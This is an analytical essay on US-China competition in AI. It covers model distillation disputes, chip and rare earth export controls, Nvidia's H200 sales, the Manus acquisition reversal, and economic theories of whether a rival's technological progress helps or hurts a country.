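American developers complain that some Chinese laboratories have distilled American models by sending them many questions and training their own models on the answers. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and American laboratories use it to make small versions of their large models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and Anthropic has since made similar accusations against Chinese developers. The US government shares the concern and sees distillation as one way for Chinese companies to gain ground despite chip controls. DeepSeek answered in a 2025 article in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained its model on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained some text written by AI models, so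 its model could have learned from those models indirectly. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because the American companies hold their models' usage records and the Chinese companies hold the training data.

If the accusations are true, an American model is both an input to a Chinese one and its competitor. Suppose a Chinese laboratory buys $5 million of answers from an American model, saves $50 million in research, and the next year takes $40 million of the American laboratory's sales with its own model. The American laboratory would have been better off refusing the $5 million, so it has a commercial reason, besides any security reason, to keep Chinese customers out. A Chinese developer can also learn more from the answers of a better American model, so American progress helps it compete.

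Ending distillation entirely would slow Chinese laboratories only to the extent that they rely on it, which is unclear. They also publish their own research and have made models cheaper to run through methods such as mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a small part of the model for each token. American companies also build on Chinese work, as Cursor did. About 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, start from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Exame. Alibaba invites this use, while the American laboratories prohibit distillation of their models.

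### What Washington could restrict

Two committees of the House of Representatives are investigating the spread of Chinese models and its possible economic and security risks. The defence budget law for the 2026 fiscal year already requires the Pentagon to remove any AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, and forbids contractors to use it.

Such bans work best when the supplier's name is on the product. Cursor acknowledged only after releasing Composer 2 that it had started from a Chinese model, and many customers of other software cannot tell which model it runs on. Requiring companies to disclose the model behind a product would help customers find out. This would cost much less than a ban, because companies like Lindy could keep their savings while customers with security worries went elsewhere. But the requirement would be hard to enforce for models that several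 companies had modified in turn, and a model's origin is weak evidence of whether it is safe to use.

Rules for American developers also affect the competition. A draft executive order would have let the government review new models for up to 90 days before release. President Trump cancelled the signing for the second time on July 8, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. If Chinese models are seven months behind and face no equivalent review, a 90-day delay would cut the lead that customers see to about four months.

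Existing trade restrictions do little to stop American companies from using Chinese models. Since January 2025, Zhipu has been on a US government list that restricts its access to American technology but doesn't stop Americans from using its models. In June 2026, Coinbase's chief executive said that the company was trying out Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as a default model.

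## Whether each country's industry needs the other's supplies

The American and Chinese governments both restrict trade in chips and minerals more heavily than trade in AI models. American companies can download almost any Chinese open-weight model, but Chinese laboratories can't freely buy the American chips they want for training. Chips and minerals are complements to the products that depend on them, so a government that withholds them usually costs its own sellers money too. The harm to buyers depends on how soon they can find another supplier.

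### The countries behind one chip

Nvidia designed its H200 chip in California but owns no factory that could make it, so TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML makes the machines' light source in California and buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany.

Japanese companies supply most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which the lithography machine prints the chip's pattern. TSMC then packages the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which deliver data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

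China mainly supplies materials. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into strong magnets for the precise motors in chipmaking machines, robots and weapons. In 2024, China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). China also produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips (*China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, The Straits Times, 2026).

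| Link | Main suppliers | How replaceable they are |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Huawei designs usable but weaker chips |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | No other company sells one |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung and Intel could take over some of the work, but slowly |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Each could cover part of another's output; Chinese makers are behind |
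| Advanced photoresist | Japanese companies | Few alternatives, and chipmakers must test any new one at length |
| Refined rare earths and gallium | China | Other countries have raw materials but need years to build refineries |

EUV machines are the hardest of these to replace. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older lithography machines and expose the same layer several times to draw fine patterns. Each extra exposure adds cost and can introduce defects, so fewer of the chips work. JPMorganChase analysts expect no Chinese competitor to threaten ASML for a decade, so they in effect expect this handicap to last.

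Rare earth refining is an older and simpler technology than chipmaking. Australia and the United States have mines, but refining pollutes, and cheap Chinese supplies have driven most competitors out of the business. An American shortage of refined metals would therefore probably end sooner than China's shortage of advanced chips. It could also start sooner, because a data centre that can't get new chips can keep running its old ones, while a car factory that runs out of magnets may have to close. Ford closed a Chicago factory for about a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets, about a month after China introduced new controls.

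Most of the companies that China can't replace are not American. To keep their products out of China, the US government has to either get their home governments to cooperate or claim authority over the products because they contain or depend on American technology.

### Nvidia's sales since 2022

In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China without a licence. The limits depended on a chip's computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly. They were still very useful. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A year after the first controls, the government tightened the rules to catch chips designed to fall just under the limits, as HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* recounts.

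Nvidia then made the H20, with about 15% of the H100's computing speed but more memory. Running a model often depends more on memory than on computing speed, so the H20 was poor for training but fairly good for answering users' questions. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then, the Chinese government had become an obstacle too. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

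In December 2025, Trump cleared the H200, a chip nearly seven times as fast as the H20, for approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the rule that followed in January. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and only if this didn't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to those customers. The chips had to enter the United States for testing by an independent laboratory, and they incurred a 25% tariff on entry. The government probably taxed the chips on their way in because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

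The Commerce Department then approved far more chips than Nvidia delivered. Records that Congress published in November include requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, and approvals for more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The department granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, but by May no customer had received an H200 (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

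In August the Chinese government let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, deciding case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). It did not approve large shipments. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong. Chinese buyers clearly wanted more, since by the end of October a seller on mainland China's unofficial market was asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

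Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter to October 25. This is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 H200s. If few had arrived by July, Nvidia must have shipped nearly all of them afterwards, and if it had sold them all that quarter, it would have received at most $4,000 each. Yet CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined sticker price that works out at nearly $12,000 a card. The stockpile may be smaller than the two anonymous sources said, or Nvidia may have recorded much of the revenue in another quarter or region.

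On November 17 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia could afford to stop, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue that Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

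In early December 2026, American rules still allowed licensed sales of H200 chips, but Nvidia had stopped making them and the Chinese government was admitting only small quantities. The US government has never licensed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for China, though some have arrived anyway. Arora's *Trump praises Jensen Huang as ‘the greatest’* describes loan documents in which a Shanghai company used a rack of Blackwell chips as security for $14 million.

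### What each side expected from the sales

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the company should sell to China, and he repeated the argument to Congress on December 1. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports his view that sales earn income in a market he put at $50 billion and that Chinese companies that build on Nvidia's chips come to depend on American technology. He also argues that a complete ban would give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market in which to improve. Nvidia gains if legislators believe this, but the reasoning about protected markets is sound, and countries have often used tariffs to give their own industries time to improve.

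Opponents of the sales want to deny computing power to a rival. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so the 879,000 approved chips would have raised ChinaTalk's central estimate of Chinese firms' computing power by about 30%, and the 3.4 million requested would have more than doubled it. Opponents also care who buys the chips. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, had approval for 272,000 of them. Amodei again argued against selling in January 2026.

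Huang expected a ban to speed up the growth of China's own chip industry and sales to slow it. His opponents thought the Chinese government would build that industry in any case, so sales would only give Chinese laboratories more computing power in the meantime.

Events after December 2025 fit the opponents' prediction better. The US government offered the chips, and the Chinese government turned most of them away to protect its own chipmakers. It had set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, three years before its AI plan. Huang's supporters can fairly reply that the offer came too late. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies overwhelmingly bought Nvidia chips, and many became serious customers of Huawei only because of a shortage.

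Opponents also predicted that H200s would help Chinese laboratories catch up. This is mostly untested because so few have arrived, but the threefold rise in the unofficial price suggests that Chinese companies valued them highly.

Both American camps also paid too little attention to a compromise that the Chinese government could impose. CNA cites a report that officials would let companies buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in all for training models, and wanted them to prioritise Chinese chips for running models. This would be a poor result for both camps, because Chinese laboratories would get Nvidia chips for the work where Chinese chips are weakest, while Huawei would keep the customers whom Huang hoped to make dependent on American technology.

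### The power to watch and to cut off

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article in *International Security* by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how a state can use trade to coerce others. Economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs through which most transactions pass. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

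Their main examples include SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American tools or software, so it can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying Huawei. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, extends American controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power.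 The threshold is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licences, unless the buyer is American.

The rule could also help the US government learn a good deal about who rents computing power to Chinese laboratories. An exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own them indirectly. If the data centre won't provide the information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), however, describes the aim only as preventing companies from getting around existing controls.

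China's hub is mineral refining. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. That October it claimed authority over some foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips made using American tools. Applicants for a Chinese licence must say who will use the material and for what, so the rules also let the Chinese government monitor foreign industry.

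China suspended the October measures and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony in November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce. It has since extended both suspensions by two months. The rare earth measures are now suspended until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, and the mineral ban until January 27. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing requirement remains, as does a ban on mineral exports to the American military.

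### Why a threat wears out

A government that cuts off a buyer gives the buyer a reason not to depend on it again. Suppose a Chinese company can buy a certain amount of computing power for $100 with American chips or $130 with Chinese ones. If the American supply stops after the company has built its systems around those chips, it loses another $200. If the chance of a cutoff is *q*, the American option costs $100 + $200*q* on average, so the Chinese chips are cheaper when *q* is above 15%. If new orders help the Chinese chipmaker improve and its price falls to $110, that threshold drops to 5%.

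A government that counts losses to its whole economy will want to switch suppliers earlier than any single company does. This explains why Chinese officials have had to hold back Alibaba and ByteDance, which would still buy from Nvidia if allowed. It also weakens Huang's argument, because cheap American chips encourage dependence only while buyers trust the supply, and the three-month halt in H20 sales in 2025 gave them good reason not to.

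China's mineral controls have had a similar effect. In 2025 the Pentagon took a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price well above the market price. But Japan's experience suggests that such efforts take a long time. After China interrupted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan helped finance an Australian producer, Lynas. A decade or so later, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports had fallen from about 90% to about 60%, a large drop that still left Japan dependent on China.

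A government can try to preserve its power over supplies by using it rarely, as China may be doing when it suspends its bans instead of repealing them. Two-month extensions do only a little to preserve that power, because American buyers who are sure of supplies for just two months have a strong reason to look for other suppliers. Each side will still need some of the other's supplies for years, so the truce is in both their interests, but it also gives each side time to reduce that need. According to The Straits Times, China called the November rule on rented computing a breach of the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. It still renewed the pause on its mineral ban about a week later.

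### Joint research and the movement of scientists

Neither government can withhold scientific knowledge as easily as goods. In *China and the U.S. Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together* (2024), AlShebli and colleagues analysed more than 5 million AI papers and 350,000 scientists. China and the United States were each the largest source of AI scientists moving to the other. Those who moved often kept working with colleagues in the country they had left, although joint US-China papers remained rare overall.

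AlShebli and colleagues then matched joint papers with similar papers that either country had produced alone. The joint papers had more impact throughout the period since 2000. Collaboration may not have caused the difference, because a strong laboratory in Beijing can attract a strong partner at Stanford more easily than a weak one can, and the two might have written influential papers separately. Matching reduces this problem when it accounts for measurable signs of quality, such as a scientist's earlier citations, but it can't account for an unusually good idea that persuaded both teams to work together.

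Studies of political tension come closer to showing cause and effect, because scientists did not choose when the tension rose. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened after the US National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018. Among some 113,000 American scientists, it compares those who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese ties became less productive relative to the others, especially when the measure included citations. The effect in AI could be different, because the study covered mostly medical research, and AI companies publish less and depend less on government grants.

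*Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 working paper by Flynn and colleagues, looked at science more widely. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who came became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The paper estimates that anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by between 2% and 6%. Scientists in China cited American work much less, but this didn't noticeably reduce their productivity.

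The American industry has a lot to lose if fewer Chinese researchers come. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Most who come stay. A Carnegie Endowment study found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If fewer students come, the loss will therefore appear gradually, as fewer new researchers join those already there.

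### Meta's purchase of Manus

Both capital and talent crossed the border in the case of Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports for its users. Its developer, the start-up Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and used both American and Chinese models. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led one of its funding rounds. In 2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

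Chinese regulators began reviewing Manus's sale to Meta in January 2026, and in March they barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. In April, China's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to cancel the deal, which had already closed. A person briefed on the agency's thinking told the Financial Times that the order was meant to deter similar deals and gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

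Unwinding the deal took months because Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) notes that some users stood to lose the data they had created with the service.

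Meta and the founders had both expected to gain from the sale, so China's order hurt both sides if we count only company profits. But the Chinese government feared that successful teams would take their skills abroad and sell them to American companies after China had paid to train them. The order may keep some of these teams in China, but it may also persuade ambitious founders to leave before they have built anything that regulators would want to keep there.

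The United States restricts capital too. Since January 2025 it has barred many American investments in Chinese AI companies or required investors to notify the government of them. An American investor now has to consider both governments' rules before funding a Chinese founder, even one who has moved to Singapore.

### How far the two countries have separated

A few blocked deals can give a misleading idea of how far two economies have separated. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) builds a broader measure from patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on. An inventor would be as likely to cite a relevant patent from the other country as one from home if the two countries formed a single technological system, and would never cite across the border if the two were completely separate.

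In an invented example, suppose Chinese inventors cite the average American patent 60% as often as the average Chinese one, and American inventors cite the average Chinese patent 20% as often as the average American one. The two rates average 40%, so the countries are 60% of the way to complete separation. The 40-point difference between the rates measures China's dependence on American technology. If both rates were 40%, the countries would be just as separate, but neither would depend more on the other.

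Han, Jiang and Mei found that China and the United States became steadily more integrated over the first two decades of this century. China's dependence on the United States grew in the first decade but shrank in the second, before the 2022 chip controls and while Chinese and American inventors were still drawing closer together. An early version of the paper also linked decoupling to more Chinese patents but lower productivity among Chinese firms, which suggests that inventing everything at home has a downside.

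The patent measure tracks the flow of ideas, so it can miss a break in trade. A Huawei engineer can cite an Nvidia patent without being able to buy the chip it describes. Patent offices also take years to publish and grant applications, and the data end before the main chip controls began. Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese citations of American science fell sharply between 2016 and 2019, when the patent measure still showed integration. Patents often cite inventions that are many years old, so a political break may show up later in patents than in scientific papers.

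## Whether a country loses when a rival's technology improves

If the two economies separated completely, each would give up whatever it gains from the other's progress. Economists have long argued about how large that gain is and whether it can turn into a loss.

Krugman (1994) argues in *Competitiveness* that President Clinton was wrong to describe each nation as "like a big corporation competing in the global marketplace". Coca-Cola and Pepsi sell almost nothing to each other's workers, so when Pepsi does well, Coca-Cola usually does worse. The United States and Japan also sell competing products, but each is one of the other's main customers and suppliers. When Japanese factories improve, Americans get better and cheaper imports, and the Japanese have more to spend on American goods.

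Krugman accepted that a country could in principle lose. If it had to keep cutting its export prices, it might produce more each year and still be able to buy less. To see whether worsening terms of trade (the price of a country's exports relative to its imports) had hurt Americans, he compared the growth of output per hour with the growth of what that output could buy. From 1959 to 1973 they grew almost equally, at 1.85% and 1.87% a year. From 1973 to 1990 output per hour grew by 0.73% a year and its purchasing power by 0.65%. That gap adds up to a loss of about 1.4% over 17 years, and higher oil prices must explain some of it. Nearly all of the slowdown in the growth of American living standards came from slower productivity growth at home.

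ITIF (2011), a Washington think tank for technology policy, replied that a country that denies it is in a race is sure to lose. It cited its own ranking, which put the United States last among 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation over the previous decade. But a country that starts near the top has less room to improve, and the ranking doesn't show that improvement elsewhere made Americans poorer.

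Krugman was writing about living standards. He granted that countries are rivals for status and power, and that those that grow faster rise in political rank. The rest of the economics here also measures what people can buy, so it is little help in judging who would win a war.

### When Chinese progress helps Americans and when it hurts

Krugman's figures suggest that no large loss had happened by 1990, but they don't show that one couldn't happen. Samuelson's *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) works through an example in which Chinese progress makes Americans permanently poorer. Samuelson calls the two products good 1 and good 2, but "software" and "machines" are easier to follow.

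The United States has 100 workers, and each can make 2 units of software or 0.5 machines. China has 1,000 workers, and each can make 0.05 units of software or 0.2 machines. American workers are more productive at both, but their advantage is much larger in software. People in both countries spend half their income on each product. Samuelson measures a country's real income by the geometric mean of what it consumes, √(software × machines).

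Without trade, each country divides its workers evenly. Americans get 100 units of software and 25 machines, so their income is √(100 × 25) = 50. With free trade, the United States makes only software and China makes only machines, 200 of each. They exchange one for one, so each country consumes 100 of both and its income doubles to 100.

Samuelson then lets Chinese technology improve in two different ways. The table gives the result of each.

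| Situation | Americans consume (software, machines) | American income | Chinese consume (software, machines) | Chinese income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 100, 25 | 50 | 25, 100 | 50 |
| Free trade | 100, 100 | 100 | 100, 100 | 100 |
| Free trade, after Chinese workers become 4 times better at machines | 100, 400 | 200 | 100, 400 | 200 |
| Free trade, after Chinese workers become 16 times better at software | 100, 25 | 50 | 400, 100 | 200 |

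The difference comes from how much software America must trade for a machine. Making a machine in America means giving up 4 units of software, so America gains by buying one from China for 1 unit. When China gets better at making machines, America can buy one for a quarter of a unit and gains more. When China gets better at software, its workers can earn more by writing software, and they will no longer make a machine for less than 4 units. America can make its own machines on those terms, so trade stops. America then loses its gains from trade, even though its workers are as productive as before.

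In the same example, Americans lose when China's improvement in software makes the two countries similar, but they would recover if China pulled far enough ahead. If Chinese workers become only 4 times better at software, American income doesn't change, because the Chinese still do at least as well by making machines. At 8 times better, a machine costs 2 units of software and American income falls to about 71. It reaches its lowest point, 50, at 16 times, when the two countries are equally good at software relative to machines. If China became 64 times better, Americans would switch to making machines, sell them at 16 units of software each, and get back to 100.

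Samuelson admitted that a case in which trade disappears is extreme, so he added another with a third product that both countries make at first. Chinese productivity in that product then doubles, and American producers stop making it. World income rises by 19% and trade in the third product grows, but American income falls by 20.6%.

None of this is a case for tariffs. In the last row of the table there is no trade left to tax, and Samuelson warned that countries that try to defend themselves with tariffs often harm themselves. The example gives some support to slowing the spread of technology, since Americans would have kept an income of 100 if China had never learned to write software. But few real controls could hold back Chinese software without also holding back Chinese machines, which would deny Americans the rise to 200.

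Samuelson also treated all Americans as identical. He considered this his most important omission, because a country's average income can rise while many of its workers lose. He saw little evidence that the winners compensate the losers.

### Industries that are hard to enter

In Samuelson's example, ten workers can start an industry as well as a thousand can, but a new carmaker needs huge factories and a network of dealers before it can compete. Ralph Gomory, a former head of research at IBM, and the economist William Baumol studied trade in such industries in their 2000 book *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests*. Sha and Hughes reprint its opening chapter in *New Thinking in International Trade*.

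When an industry is this hard to enter, the country that already has it tends to keep it, even if it got there by accident, for instance because a war led its government to spend heavily on aircraft. The United States could end up making semiconductors and aircraft while Japan makes cars, or semiconductors and cars while Japan makes aircraft, and market forces would preserve either pattern. The patterns that are best for one country tend to be poor for its trading partner.

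Gomory and Baumol concluded that a rich country gains when a very poor partner develops, but only up to a point. After that, each additional industry the partner acquires makes the rich country poorer. A country's income is world income multiplied by the country's share of it. In an invented example, the United States starts with 90% of a world income of 100, or 90. As its partner develops, world income grows to 150 and the American share drops to 70%, or 105. When the partner catches up, world income reaches 170 and the American share drops to 50%, or 85.

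In 2000 Gomory and Baumol placed India and Indonesia on the helpful side of the turning point and Germany and Japan on the harmful side. It is hard to say where China stands today, because although the average Chinese income is still far below the American one, Gomory and Baumol expected the turning point to come while the partner was still much poorer. At a 2006 conference on their work and Samuelson's, the economist Phillip Swagel accepted the theory but argued that in practice China's rise had significantly benefited American consumers. Other participants thought the United States was already losing.

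### What China's growth did to incomes elsewhere

Hsieh and Ossa tried to measure the effect in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China* (2016). They estimated how much productivity rose in each Chinese industry between 1995 and 2007, mainly from a government survey of industrial firms. They then put those increases into a model of the world's 14 largest economies and held everything else constant, because so much else changed in the world economy over those years that comparing incomes before and after would not isolate the effect.

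The model allows for changes in the terms of trade and for firms and profits to move between countries. The movement of profits is important for AI because much of what a leading laboratory earns is profit on knowledge that others lack.

Over the 12 years, the effect on other countries' incomes ranged from a loss of 0.2% to a gain of 0.2%, with an average of zero. For the American economy today, 0.2% would be about $60 billion a year. The effects were small partly because, on average, only 1.3% of these countries' total expenditure in 2007 went to Chinese goods. Chinese progress also wasn't concentrated in the kinds of industry that would clearly help or hurt others.

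The result depends on the model. In a February 2011 draft, Hsieh and Ossa (2011) found an average gain of 0.48% outside China between 1992 and 2007. By September, the effects in a revised draft ranged from a loss of 1.2% to a gain of 3.6%. The averages also do not show local harm. Hsieh and Ossa cite research by David Autor and others, who found higher unemployment and lower wages in the parts of the United States most exposed to Chinese imports.

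*The Global Welfare Impact of China* (Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) tests Samuelson's worry with a model of 75 countries. It compares two scenarios in which Chinese productivity rises by an average of 14%. In the balanced scenario, every industry improves equally. In the unbalanced one, China's weakest industries catch up, which is the kind of progress that hurts Americans in Samuelson's example.

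| Average change in income | Balanced growth | Unbalanced growth |
|---|---|---|
| China | +11.43% | +10.57% |
| The 74 other countries | +0.01% | +0.42% |
| OECD members (mostly rich countries) | +0.01% | +0.17% |

Other countries did better when China caught up in its weak industries, the opposite of what we would expect from Samuelson's example. This is because most countries have many trading partners. China is relatively good at making clothing, as are dozens of other countries, and relatively bad at making computers and precision instruments, which few countries make well. When China gets better at making those products, it becomes more like the United States but less like the typical supplier, and the world gets more of these scarce goods.

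Di Giovanni and colleagues derive this from a simpler version of the model. Suppose three countries trade freely and have equal costs, and let *T* be a country's level of technology in industry A or B. For a given average level of Chinese technology, the ratio of *T* in A to *T* in B that is worst for everyone is

(T of US in A + T of third country in A) / (T of US in B + T of third country in B).

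If the United States has a productivity of 4 in A and 1 in B, and the third country has 1 in A and 4 in B, the ratio of Chinese productivity in A to that in B that is worst for Americans is (4 + 1)/(1 + 4) = 1. Americans are therefore better off if China's ratio rises from 1 to 4, even though it then matches their own exactly. Without the third country, 4 would be the worst ratio, as Samuelson found.

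Some countries still lost from China's presence in world trade. Compared with a world in which China doesn't trade, the United States gained 0.11% and Malaysia 0.80%, but Honduras lost 0.27% and El Salvador 0.21%. The losers mostly made clothing and textiles. In general, the more a country's exports resembled China's, the less it gained.

### What a rival's research is worth

These trade models take each country's technology as given, so they leave out what companies learn from one another. A rival's research can give a company useful ideas, but it can also help the rival make a better product and take the company's customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) gives a way to separate these two effects.

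They measured how close American companies were to one another in two respects. Two companies are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in products if they sell in the same industries. Apple and Intel, for example, were close in technology but sold mostly different things. For each company *i* they then added up everyone else's research, weighted by closeness:

knowledge available to *i* = sum over *j* of (closeness in technology of *i* and *j*) × (research of *j*)

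rivalry facing *i* = sum over *j* of (closeness in products of *i* and *j*) × (research of *j*).

Many pairs of companies are close in only one of these two respects, so Bloom and colleagues could estimate the two effects separately. To check that research was the cause, they used changes in tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

More research by companies working on similar technologies raised a company's productivity and market value, while more research by its product rivals lowered its market value. The first effect was larger. An extra dollar of research returned an estimated 21 cents a year to the company that paid for it and 55 cents to the economy as a whole.

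That comparison overstates how much a country benefits when a foreign rival improves. The 55-cent figure rightly excludes sales that one American company takes from another, because the economy as a whole loses nothing. But when a Chinese company takes those sales, the lost profit leaves the country. Knowledge may also spread less easily between countries than within one, though Chinese and American AI researchers read one another's papers within days.

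*Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) argues that a company can gain from being copied. This can happen in industries such as software, where each invention builds on the last and different companies try different ways to improve it.

Suppose an invention earns a laboratory $100 million if nobody copies it and $60 million if others do. Working alone, the laboratory has a 20% chance of finding the next improvement, and the same chance again after each success. Its expected earnings are 100 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …), or $125 million. If imitators also look for improvements, and the laboratory can copy theirs, the chance that somebody finds the next one might be 60%. The laboratory then expects 60 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …), or $150 million. It gains from imitation whenever the imitators raise the chance above 52%. These figures are invented and leave out the cost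 of research, but they show that imitation helps the inventor only if the imitators also make improvements.

### Applying this to the AI stack

Comparable estimates for AI are hard to find, so for now one has to reason from the older work. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate how AI might raise output in China and the United States, and conclude that China could catch up. But in their equations each country's output depends only on its own workers, capital and AI agents. No goods or ideas cross the border, so American output would be the same if China had no AI.

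Samuelson's harmful case best fits the model layer, because the United States exports models and China is improving at making them. Suppose American laboratories earn $100 billion a year from Americans and $50 billion from foreigners, and Chinese competition halves their prices without changing how much anyone uses. The laboratories lose $75 billion. American customers save $50 billion, so the country is $25 billion worse off, and foreign customers gain that $25 billion. The country's loss shrinks if cheaper models let American businesses do useful work they couldn't afford before, and it disappears if those benefits reach $25 billion.

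So the effect on American income depends mainly on foreign sales and new uses at home, and much less on domestic revenue, which gets most of the attention. Domestic revenue is also still small. By Menlo Ventures' estimate, American companies' spending on the leading American models in 2026 was about 0.4% of American national income.

When Chinese chips improve, China also gets better at making something the United States exports. The loss of American sales inside China would be modest, because Nvidia's licensed sales there are already small. The loss would be larger if Huawei began to win customers in other countries, though Nvidia's suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea would bear part of it, and gains to American users of Chinese models would offset some of the rest.

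Robots look more like Samuelson's machines. China already exports them, and American buyers gain as they improve. The same progress hurts Japan and Germany, which export factory robots themselves. Gomory and Baumol would add that robot making rewards scale, so if the United States let the industry settle in China, entering it later might be very expensive. That would matter for American income only if robot making turned out to be more valuable than what Americans did instead.

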